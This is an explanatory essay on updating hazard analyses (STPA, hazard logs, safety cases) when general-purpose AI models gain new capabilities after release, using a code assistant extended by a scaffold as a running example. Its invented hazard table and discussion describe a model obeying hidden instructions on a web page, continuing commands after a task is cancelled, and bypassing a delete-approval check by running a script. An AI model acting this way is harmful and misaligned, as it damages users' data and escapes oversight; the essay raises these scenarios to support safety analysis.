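# Keeping hazard analyses current when AI models show new capabilities after release

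## What does safety engineering expect to know before a system operates?

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out in advance how a system could do harm and what conditions must hold to prevent it. Most of the tools for this are 50 to 70 years old, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). With the older ones, such as fault tree analysis, engineers look for parts that may fail and for chains of failures that end in an accident. With a newer one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from unacceptable outcomes and work back to the control that has to prevent them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method and its vocabulary for people who want to apply it.

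A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system will not accept, such as death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Engineers distinguish the two because they control the system but often do not control its surroundings. At a nuclear plant, they cannot control the wind and have little control over where the nearest town lies, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. The release is the hazard, and deaths downwind are the loss. Engineers do not count a risky state as a hazard if the system must enter it to do its job. An aircraft in flight can crash, but it has to fly, so they list "aircraft comes too close to another aircraft" as a hazard rather than "aircraft in flight".

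A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard. Engineers usually write it by stating the opposite of the hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart. Engineers record the results in a hazard log, which they keep up to date with the known hazards, their causes, the measures against them and who is responsible for each.

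### STPA on a train door

An automatic train door is small enough to take through all four steps of the method.

The analysis starts with losses and hazards. For the train doors, the loss is that a passenger dies or is hurt. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation that uses this example, lists hazards including doors that close on a person in the doorway, doors that open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and passengers being unable to get out in an emergency. Each hazard leads to a constraint, such as that the doors must stay shut while the train moves. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep the list of hazards to about seven to ten entries and to leave out causes, such as a door motor failing, which are considered later in the analysis.

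Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands that people and components send each other and the information they get back. The door controller sends "open" and "close" to a motor. Sensors report the door's position and whether the doorway is clear, and other inputs give the train's speed, position and any emergency alarm. A fuller diagram would also include people, with the driver above the controller and the railway's management above the driver. Every controller works from a process model, its internal record of the state of the thing it controls, and that record can be wrong.

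The third step is to check the commands for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The command "open", for example, is unsafe at 80 kilometres an hour, though not in itself. Leveson and Thomas hold that a command can be unsafe in exactly four ways.

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No "open" when the train has stopped with a fire on board | Passengers cannot get out |
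| The controller gives it in the wrong context | "Open" while the train is moving | Door open on a moving train |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | "Close" before the last passenger has stepped clear | Door closes on a person |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | "Close" ends with the door still ajar, and the train starts | Door open on a moving train |

Going through contexts in this way also reveals conflicts between constraints. When a train has stopped in a tunnel because of a fire, the constraint against opening the doors away from a platform conflicts with the constraint that passengers must be able to get out. Somebody has to decide, preferably before a fire happens, which constraint takes priority.

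The last step is to write loss scenarios, which describe how a chain of causes could make a control action unsafe and lead to a hazard. In one scenario, the train's wheels lock and slide. The wheel sensor correctly reports a speed of zero, so the controller's process model shows the train as stopped, and the controller opens the doors while the train is still moving, even though no part has broken. In another scenario, the controller gives the right command but the motor has no power. Engineers use these scenarios to derive further constraints, design changes, and tests. They link each entry back to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so that they can trace what a later change affects.

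### The assumption behind the list

The door was easy to analyze because an engineer could describe beforehand its handful of commands, the limits of its motor and sensors, and where it would run. Safety engineering generally assumes that engineers know a system's functions, limits and setting well enough to list its hazards before it operates.

This expectation is reasonable for most engineered systems because people usually specify a system's purpose before they create it, as Leveson and Thomas point out in an appendix for non-engineers. Starting safety work early also makes sense because later changes cost more and tend to work less well. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 report by Frola and Miller, who estimated that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions are made in the concept stage.

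Still, the assumption can fail for ordinary machines, as two cases in the handbook show. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile when something blocked the one the pilot had chosen. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved knew of this function. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The designers had not considered that customers would take the cars onto ferries. When the ferries moved, the device worked as intended and disabled the cars, which stopped the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived.

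### What engineers do about hazards they have not listed

Safety engineers do not treat the first list of hazards as final. Leveson and Thomas write that hazards "need not be set in stone" at the start. In their method, an analyst who finds an unsafe command that doesn't trace to any listed hazard considers whether one is missing and should be added. They also expect revisions after the system enters service. Every planned change needs a hazard analysis, including using the same system in a new environment or for a new purpose. For unplanned changes, they rely on leading indicators, which are early signs that an assumption no longer holds. Operators update the hazard log as they gain experience and report what they learn to the developers.

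American military practice is similar. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) covers hazards from design through testing, production and use to disposal. It also requires programmes to document hazards in a closed-loop tracking system, in effect a hazard log. The aim, unchanged in the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), is to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest. Some known hazards therefore remain when the system enters service, and somebody has to keep monitoring them.

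ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, explicitly covers hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. It concerns harm that vehicles cause when nothing in them has broken, for example because a driver-assistance system misreads a scene that its designers did not foresee. Engineers sort driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers cannot list the scenarios in the unknown, hazardous group, so they search for them in simulation and on the road, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

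The principle that evaluation does not stop at release is old and undisputed, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, count it among the most basic in safety engineering. Companies do not always follow it. Leveson argues that most accidents follow from changes in the assumptions on which the safety of a design rested, and that computer control and growing complexity have made design errors harder to find before use. Her word "most" calls for some caution, because she uses this argument to recommend a method she developed. But the explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands is a clear example. The plant's designers assumed that such an explosion was impossible, although the same conditions had already led to explosions at two other Shell plants. Leveson and Thomas add that companies often leave a numerical risk assessment unchanged even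 after experience in service has contradicted it.

### Why the assumption is weaker for a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many different products. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition, close to the wording of the EU's AI Act, and names large language models as the prominent kind. In Britain and the United States, people often call these models "frontier models" or "foundation models". A system combines at least one such model with other components. ChatGPT, for instance, combines a model with a content filter. Many systems also have a scaffold, or harness, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, or divides up the work. AutoGPT, an early example, runs several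 instances of a model together.

Unlike the train door, which has one purpose chosen by its designers, a general-purpose model can translate a letter, write software and answer questions about a rash. Its developer may have uses in mind, but the companies and users who later deploy or use it decide what it will do and in what setting. One puts the model behind a customer-service page, while another gives it a web browser and free access to a code repository. The developer is therefore the first who could analyse the hazards, but knows the least about where the model will operate. Those who know the setting did not build the model and may have little insight into it.

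A general-purpose model's functions are themselves uncertain, unlike the door's. The door opens because an engineer specified that it should, but developers train a general-purpose model on a very large body of data, usually from the open internet, and then find out by trial what it can do. They steer the result, but they have no specification that lists all its abilities, and a test shows only what the model did under that test's conditions.

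Feakins and colleagues see the consequence in the safety arguments that researchers have so far proposed for advanced models. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing it by firing birds at it is one step among many. The case for an AI model tends to be that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour at the point of deployment and found none. They regard this as a fault of practice and want developers to argue from earlier choices, such as what goes into the training data. That would help, but it would not supply the missing specification, because even with a carefully chosen training process, the developer has to test the resulting model to find out what it does.

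Safety engineers have long analyzed systems that include a component with no specification that can do almost any task, the human operator. STPA treats pilots and managers as controllers like any other, and Leveson and Thomas stress that the analysis does not assume they will obey. A system can therefore contain something unpredictable and still be open to analysis. AI models differ from these older systems in degree, but the difference is large. A pilot acts on the aircraft through a known set of controls, and analysts have a fair idea of what people can and cannot do. There is no comparably short list of the ways a model can act if it can run code and browse the web, and the extent of its abilities is uncertain.

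### What AI developers have in place of a hazard list

The nearest thing to an official list of AI hazards is the set of dangerous capability categories in developers' frontier safety frameworks, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when one appears. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined how developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI choose their categories. As of September 2025, the developers mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Experts may well think of the right hazards, but without a systematic method it is hard for anyone else to check what they missed.

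In the terms of the train door example, a capability is also closer to a cause than to a hazard in the STPA sense. It belongs to one component, the model, and whether it puts the whole system into a hazardous state depends on who has access, what tools the model has and what filters surround it. A list of capabilities is therefore a good guide to what a developer should test for, but a much poorer guide to which system states to prevent.

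Risk taxonomies cover a wider range of risks. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues runs from faults in training data through evaluation, deployment and cybersecurity to effects on society, and engineers can use it as a checklist to reduce the chance of overlooking something. Gipiškis and colleagues state that neither the catalogue nor any list derived from it should be treated as exhaustive. They also point to the AI Risk Repository, a directory that sorts risks by cause and domain, and to AVID, an open database to which people can submit new risks. These collections cover AI in general, so an engineer still has to work out which entries apply to a given model and how serious they are for it.

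A system card describes a particular model at release, usually with the results of the developer's safety tests and the safeguards in place. This makes it the public document most like a hazard log, but a hazard log is a running record, while a system card mostly describes the model as it stood when the developer wrote the card.

For hazard analysis, a system operates from the moment it can cause a loss, which can be well before release. A developer's own staff can use a new model on the company's code and research before any customer sees it. Testing can count as operation too. Leveson and Thomas note that test pilots deliberately put an aircraft through stresses it would not meet in normal service, so a flight test programme may have hazards of its own and needs its own analysis. The same applies to a model that testers have connected to tools or to a network. If the developer completes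 the hazard analysis only for the public launch, the analysis comes too late for the weeks or months of internal use, when staff knew least about what the model could do.

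## Which parts of a hazard analysis go out of date?

The linked entries of an STPA, from losses down to loss scenarios, depend on test results and on assumptions about users and setting. When a model shows a new capability, the losses usually stay the same, as do most of the hazards, but nearly everything below the hazards needs revision.

OpenAI's analysis of Codex is an early example from practice. Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub to write short programs from a description. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contains a first hazard analysis, mostly limited to the models in the paper. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out a fuller method. In both papers, the typical user is a programmer who receives a suggestion and decides what to do with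 it.

### A code assistant, one year apart

Suppose a company releases a similar model as a chat assistant. A programmer asks it a question and decides whether to copy and run the code it suggests. A year later, some customers run the same model in a scaffold that lets it open files, execute commands and connect to other machines. The model issues a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. The customers added this capability without the company retraining the model. This is one of several ways a model can gain capabilities after release.

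The table gives a shortened version of the company's analysis at both dates. The entries are invented. The brackets show which loss or hazard an entry traces to.

| Layer | At release: the assistant suggests code | A year later: the scaffold runs code | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss L1 | Someone loses data, money or the use of a computer system | Same | Stands |
| Loss L2 | Confidential information reaches people with no right to it | Same | Stands |
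| Hazard H1 (L1) | Data on a live system changes without approval from someone entitled to give it | Same | Stands |
| Hazard H2 (L2) | Confidential code or data leaves the customer's control | Same | Stands |
| Hazard H3 (L1, L2) | None | The system connects to outsiders' computers without their permission | New |
| Constraint SC1 (H1) | A programmer must read each suggestion before running it on a live system | The scaffold must hold every delete or overwrite command until an authorised person approves it | Reword |
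| Constraint SC2 (H2) | The chat page must warn users not to paste in passwords | The scaffold must keep passwords out of the files the model can open | Reword |
| Constraint SC3 (H3) | None | The scaffold must refuse connections to machines that are not on the customer's list | New |
| Unsafe control action (H1) | A programmer runs a suggestion on a live system without reading it | An authorised person approves a command without reading it | Reword |
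| Unsafe control action (H1) | None | The model issues a delete command while connected to the live database | New |
| Unsafe control action (H1, H3) | None | The model goes on issuing commands after the programmer has cancelled the task | New |
| Loss scenario (H1) | An inexperienced programmer trusts a suggestion that looks right | After dozens of requests in a day, the authorised person approves them by habit | Reword |
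| Loss scenario (H1) | None | The model treats the live database as a test copy because the two have similar names | New |
| Loss scenario (H2, H3) | None | A web page that the model opens contains hidden instructions, and the model carries them out | New |
| Assumption | A person stands between every suggestion and every machine | The model acts on machines directly, and a person sees only some of the commands | Reword |
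| Test evidence | Reviewers found few security holes in a sample of suggested functions | Same | Stands, but supports less |
| Test evidence | None | Results from testing the model and scaffold together on a network | New |

### What happens in each layer

Losses last because they describe what people value rather than how a product works, but they can still go out of date if analysts word them in terms of the product. Khlaaf and colleagues define four losses for Codex, and each definition begins with information that the API (the interface through which other software calls the model) creates or provides. They evidently meant this broadly, since one of their examples has the API helping to control a physical system. But a program that deletes a customer's database fits awkwardly under "information". A list of losses may also need a new entry when more people have something to lose. In the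 table, L1 refers to "someone", which covers the owners of outside computers. If the company had written "a customer loses data", it would now need another entry.

H1 and H2 still apply because people could already cause both with the chat assistant. A programmer could ruin live data by running a bad suggestion, or leak confidential code by pasting it into the chat. The scaffold adds faster ways for both to happen. An analyst had no reason to list H3, which covers unwanted connections, because the chat assistant could not connect to anything. Analysts define hazards for a system with a boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise them to draw it around the parts that the designers have some control over. The customers moved that boundary when they added the scaffold.

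Whether a constraint still holds depends on how specific it is. "Live data must not change without approval" is the reverse of H1 and holds at both dates. The more specific SC1 holds only at the first, because it assigned checking to a programmer who is no longer involved at that point in the process.

Most of the work on unsafe control actions comes from having a new controller. The model gives no commands to any machine in the chat version, but it does in the scaffold, so analysts have to go through the four ways a command can be unsafe for each kind of command it can issue. Duration, for example, hardly matters for a suggestion on a screen but matters a good deal for a loop that somebody has to stop. The new controller also multiplies the loss scenarios. The database mix-up follows the same pattern as the locked wheels in the train door example, with the controller acting correctly on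 a wrong record of the system's state.

Three of the reworded entries, SC1 and the unsafe action and scenario beneath it, depend on the same assumption, that every suggestion goes through a person before it reaches a machine. If the company wrote that assumption down, an analyst can trace it directly to the entries that fail with it and attach an indicator that warns when it may no longer hold. Otherwise, someone has to find the three entries one at a time.

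It is easy to overlook when test evidence goes out of date, because the result stays true. Reviewers did find few holes in those functions, but that result has little bearing on what the model does with a command line.

The Codex analysis shows how much can depend on such a result. Because nobody yet fully understood what such models could do, Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex before assessing the hazards, an order they admit may seem backwards. They found that Codex could handle two or three interacting variables but struggled with four or more. It failed at programs whose parts run at the same time and worked best on tasks that fit into one function or module.

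Khlaaf and colleagues used these findings in a table of risks, which gives each hazard a number for severity and a letter for likelihood. One hazard was that the model might give malicious people the means to build weapons or aerospace systems that normally only states can build. They rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not yet write code beyond narrow and tightly specified tasks. Under their scheme, a 1E risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it. At 1D, one step more likely, senior management has to decide whether to accept the risk. At 1C, the developer must stop operations. They wrote that the risk might rise as the model advanced, and they named continuous evaluation as the check. Later coding models work across whole repositories, so the reason for rating the hazard improbable no longer holds, though its description would need hardly any change.

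One of the controls they proposed for it, limiting how many helper functions the model could generate, is also out of date. The limit was sensible when the model had only just begun to produce helper functions, but customers who want whole programs would not accept it.

### Do hazards themselves go out of date?

There is a respectable argument that hazards don't go out of date, and that any hazard that seems to have done so was badly written. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to describe a hazardous state in terms general enough to apply whether the cause is a technical failure, a design error, a wrong requirement or human action. A new capability is then one more cause. For example, "Doors open while the train is moving" applies whether the cause is locked wheels, a software fault or a door controller that hasn't been invented yet. On this view, an analyst who learns that a model can now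 run commands writes new loss scenarios but doesn't change the hazards. This fits Leveson and Thomas's method, which includes changes over time in the controlled process or its environment among the causes that scenarios should cover.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that calling a harm an unintended consequence means only that nobody anticipated it, and that in many cases somebody could have. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 1,159 candidate hazards for a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails, then merged them into 50. One was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions, which they say they would not have thought of without the method. This single example shows that a team can list far more hazards than it would think of unaided, but it can't show that the list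 would include the ones that later matter.

An analyst can make any hazard permanent by making it vague, which weakens the argument. "The system contributes to serious harm" will need no revision however capable models become. But the resulting constraint is that the system must not contribute to serious harm, and no tester could check whether a product meets it. Leveson and Thomas rule out such entries. They tell analysts to avoid the word "unsafe" in a hazard, and report that some who wrote "aircraft experiences an unsafe state" then struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases.

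Analysts need details of the design to write constraints that can be checked. The handbook gives the example of an aircraft on the ground coming too close to other objects. Preventing this hazard means controlling how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers. The handbook then treats slowing down too little after landing as a separate hazard, and derives the constraint that the aircraft must decelerate within a set number of seconds and at a set minimum rate. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) separates the two levels in a similar way. A high-level constraint has the form "Controller X shall not allow A", while a detailed one requires the controller to give a particular command within so many seconds of a particular event. An engineer can test the detailed constraint because it specifies a controller, a command, a condition and a time, but a change to any of these can make it obsolete.

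For the aircraft this is a small drawback. An aircraft on the ground can approach an obstacle under its own power only by speeding up, slowing down or turning, so the list of things to control is complete. There is no such short list for a model with a command line. SC1, as reworded, requires the scaffold to hold every delete or overwrite command for approval. Suppose the model writes a short script that empties a table in the live database, then issues a command to run it. The scaffold lets that command through because it is neither a delete nor an overwrite, and the data is lost even though the scaffold complied with SC1. This can happen without malice, since a script is often the convenient way to do a job.

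H1 still applies after the script has run, which is a strong point for those who argue that hazards last. Anyone can compare the log of changes with the list of approvals and see that live data changed without approval. H1 is both durable and checkable because it describes an observable state without specifying a command. Most hazards for AI systems could probably be written at that level, which would leave analysts with less to revise.

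But H1 can be checked mainly after the event. To prevent the deletion, engineers have to build a mechanism that intercepts particular actions, and that mechanism will be specific and will go out of date. The objection therefore holds for nearly everything that engineers build and test. H3 also counts against the strong claim that hazards never go out of date. A better analyst could perhaps have written a hazard broad enough to include it, such as "the system affects computers without their owners' permission", but when the product could only display text, this would have meant guessing at a future product, and there is no obvious place to stop guessing.

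### Recording change in the control structure

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) try to make STPA itself account for change. They applied the method to three systems: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They used what they learned to write a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

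The term "emergent hazards over time" covers hazards that did not exist at the initial design, or that nobody could analyse then, and that arise as the model, its use or the organisation around it changes. The insulin algorithm, for instance, keeps adjusting its doses while it treats a patient. STPA defines hazards more strictly, and some of these would not count as new under its definition. A patient with too much insulin is in the same hazardous state before and after the algorithm adapts, although the adaptation creates a new way of reaching that state. The part of the definition about hazards that nobody could analyse is more useful. It fits the Codex entry on weapons, where the hazard was listed but the model could do too little for anyone to study how it would come about.

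PHASE gives each kind of change a place in the control diagram. If a model's output changes, the analyst revises the control action, meaning the information or constraint that a doctor or artist receives. If what the model has learned internally changes, the analyst revises the process model of that component. If people change how they evaluate the model, the analyst revises the feedback between the model and its developers. Components can also change position in the diagram. The sepsis warning normally advises doctors, who are above it. If a hospital requires them to use it, the warning constrains their decisions and becomes a controller, even though its code hasn't changed. The code assistant also becomes a controller when customers connect it to a command line.

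Rismani and colleagues recommend updating the analysis especially when the control diagram changes, and they warn that new abilities in generative models may appear as new control actions. This advice works for the scaffold because the customers' change adds arrows from the model to the machines, and an analyst who redraws the diagram is very unlikely to miss them.

Watching for changes in the diagram works less well when a capability grows but the arrows stay the same. Suppose users of the original chat assistant find a way to prompt it to write working attack code. A person still types a question and the assistant still displays text, so the diagram is unchanged. PHASE has a place to record the new output once somebody knows about it, but an analyst who waits for the diagram to change will not look for it. Meanwhile, the likelihood ratings and test evidence are out of date. The Codex rating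 would have gone out of date in this way.

Rismani and colleagues describe loss scenarios from evolving capabilities, in which retraining, updates or wider use make the safeguards inadequate, as unique to AI. This slightly overstates the case, since the rental cars that disabled themselves on ferries were also a case of wider use and were not AI. A general-purpose model is unusual because it can turn out to do more than its makers knew, even when nobody has altered it or moved it to a new setting. Unlike the code assistant, none of the three systems is an agent, meaning a model that plans and carries out tasks through tools. Rismani and colleagues expect the method to help with agents too, but they have not tried it.

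### What it costs to repeat the analysis

If most of the lower layers need revision each time, whether anyone revises them will depend on how much work it takes. Mylius expects developers to reuse many elements of an STPA across deployments and perhaps across products, so the work put into the first one would also serve later ones. He also argues that the control structure makes updates easier, because an analyst can see on the diagram which control actions a change affects instead of searching through prose or asking colleagues what they remember.

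He extends this to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. His top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a given context. The claims below it are that each loss is prevented, then that each hazard is prevented, and so on through control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, down to evidence that particular measures are in place. When a change or an incident invalidates something at the bottom, developers follow the links upwards and revise only the claims that depended on it. For the code assistant, they would start from the assumption about a person in between, and could leave the losses and two of the hazards unchanged.

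Mylius's main figure for the effort involved comes from a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging evidence for the value of a first analysis, but it is little guide to the work of updating one, because the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services and Mylius gives no figures for an update. He leaves the question of how much of an analysis developers could reuse to further research. Five months is a long time in the life of an AI product, so the case for repeating STPA after every important change depends on developers being able to reuse as much as he hopes.

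Developers can save effort by concentrating on the losses that worry them most. Mylius places this choice at the third step, where analysts can skip any unsafe control action that does not lead to a priority loss. They still have to produce a detailed control structure.

Language models can do some of the drafting, but people still have to judge the results. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-4o went through all the losses of the trail chatbot in a few minutes for less than two US dollars. At 10 to 15 possible countermeasures per hazard, 50 hazards would give people 500 to 750 ideas to assess, and Hong and colleagues took only three hazards further. They remark on how quickly the analysis can become unmanageable, and their example was only a chatbot for walkers. After revising the countermeasures, an analyst is supposed to repeat the process on the new control structure.

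They also put the decision to upgrade the language model into the control diagram, as a control action by the data scientists, and asked how it could go wrong. One answer was that the data scientists might trust the new version's improvements and fail to check how it works with the software around it. This method would help with updates in general, because it makes re-analysis part of the upgrade, before the new version reaches anyone.

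That covers changes the team decides on. In the example, the customers decided to build the scaffold. The company's own diagram would still have shown a programmer between the model and every machine until someone at the company found out about the scaffold.

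## How do new capabilities surface after release?

The code assistant gained its new abilities from a scaffold that customers built. Other customers might have got new behaviour out of the same model with a better prompt, or by training it further on their own data. Each of these three changes undermines a different part of a hazard analysis, though people tend to describe them all by saying that the model "can now" do something.

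### Hidden abilities, added abilities and new settings

A model may have an ability at release that nobody has yet drawn out. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, connects every model to the games through the same simple harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games this way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the poor result to how the harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score rose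 to 38.3 percent without any retraining, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI made this comparison itself and benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize has since found the same kind of gap with a later model.

In other cases, someone adds a new ability to the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers turned GPT-3 into WebGPT. GPT-3 on its own only produces text, so no prompt could have made it look something up. The researchers gave it a web browser and trained it further on about 6,200 recordings of people using the browser to answer questions.

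Sometimes the ability stays the same and the surroundings change. The anti-theft device in the rental cars worked the same way on the ferry as on land. For language models, the nearest example in Davidson and colleagues is a 2023 system that linked copies of GPT-4 to the web and to a liquid-handling robot. When asked to make ibuprofen, for instance, the system could search for information, work out a procedure and write the code to run the hardware. Some of this ability was new, because the system could also search the robot's documentation. But a mistake in a written procedure that is harmless on a screen can start a fire once a robot carries out the procedure.

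An analyst who hears that a model "can now" do something needs to know why. If testing missed an ability the model already had, the test result in the analysis was too low, and so was any likelihood rating based on it. If somebody added the ability later, the old result was right for the model tested, but the combination of model and addition needs its own test. If only the setting changed, repeating the capability test would give the same score, and the analyst would find the fault only by rechecking the assumptions about who uses the product and where.

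Real changes often mix the three. The model in the code assistant could already write a delete command at release. The scaffold added the ability to see an error message and try again, and the live database was a new setting. Changing one thing at a time separates these effects, for example by running the released model on the original test with a better prompt. Much of the best evidence comes from comparisons like this, in which the model stays fixed.

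### Who can change what, and at what cost

Davidson and colleagues use the term post-training enhancement for any technique that improves a model's capabilities after its main training. Their 2023 survey covers old models, but the techniques it describes are still the ones people use.

Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model, so anyone with a chat window can do it. Users can put a few solved examples in front of their question, or ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step. Both methods give the model more text to process. Davidson and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning takes up to ten times the computation per answer, and solved examples between five and fifty times. Sometimes a prompt supplies a fact that the tester left out. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a test in which it had to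 make a program print a score that normal use could never produce. The prompt did not mention that this meant exploiting a security flaw. When they added one sentence to say so, the model's result within twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 out of a possible 1.

A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or a debugger. A programmer with access to the model has to connect the tool, and sometimes the model also needs further training to learn when to call it. For Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a calendar and three other tools, this training took about 0.1 percent as much computation as the original training. Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), yet it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on tests of factual knowledge and maths. It was not significantly better at translation,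 even though it could call a translation program.

A scaffold changes the process around the model. Anyone who can program can write or download one. AutoGPT, a scaffold, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023. Scaffolds need no training, but they can take a lot of computation to run. One called LATS has a model write code, test it, reflect on what went wrong and explore several approaches. On programming problems, this took about 80 times as much computation as a single answer. GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored its successor, GPT-4, with an ordinary prompt.

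Users can also pay for more attempts or longer ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5 percent per attempt, twenty attempts give a 64 percent chance. The real gain is usually smaller because attempts by the same model often fail in similar ways. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy for an attacker trying to get into a computer but harder for someone with a maths problem, who might take the most common answer or use a second model, called a verifier, to rate the answers.

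Letting a model work longer on a task may only require raising a limit in the settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each attempt at a hacking task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that such attempts cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most.

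Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer can do this, and so can customers if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Anyone with suitable hardware can do it if the developer has published the model's parameters. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it then performed roughly as well as ChatGPT in many domains. The fine-tuning used about 2.5 percent as much computation as the model's original training. Davidson and colleagues point out that a regulator who watches only for large training runs would miss changes of this size.

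### The compute-equivalent gain

Each of these results comes from a different test, and ten points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than ten points on a coding test. To put them on one scale, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into the extra training computation that would have achieved the same thing. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

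1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same amount C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google trained all its PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, so their training computation rose in proportion to the number of parameters. On some sets of maths problems, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model's results more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Changing the prompt therefore helped about as much there as using nine times the training computation (C′/C ≈ 540/62 ≈ 9).

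When there is no such pair of models, Davidson and colleagues estimate C′ from a trend. One group trained a verifier on feedback about every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the maths score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training computation had scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, 8 points are equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the computation. This assumption is doubtful. On one maths test it produces a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times the computation, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

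| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off training, as a share of original training | Computation per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one group of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts and maths, no gain on translation | 0.1% | Same |
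| LATS scaffold | Above 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Above 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Orca's fine-tuning | About 10 across a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. At that price, 1 percent is $500,000 and 0.01 percent is $5,000. A small company may therefore be able to afford an improvement that would once have required a leading laboratory.

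Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their individual figures are unreliable. They ran no experiments and relied on other people's papers, and those researchers had reason to choose tests that favored their own technique. Developers had not trained some of the models efficiently for their size, including the largest PaLM model, so the figure of 9 is probably too high. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning with data from newer models. A high gain can also mean that extra training does little to improve results on that particular test. The ratio has no meaning when a model can't do a task at all without the added technique, as with running a chemistry robot. Readers also can't multiply the gains of several techniques together, because the gains probably overlap.

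The survey still makes a good case that cheap changes after training can matter as much as a large increase in training, but it doesn't reliably show how much any one of them adds today. For example, OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply, so the models already provide some of what users once gained by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

### One model, two scaffolds

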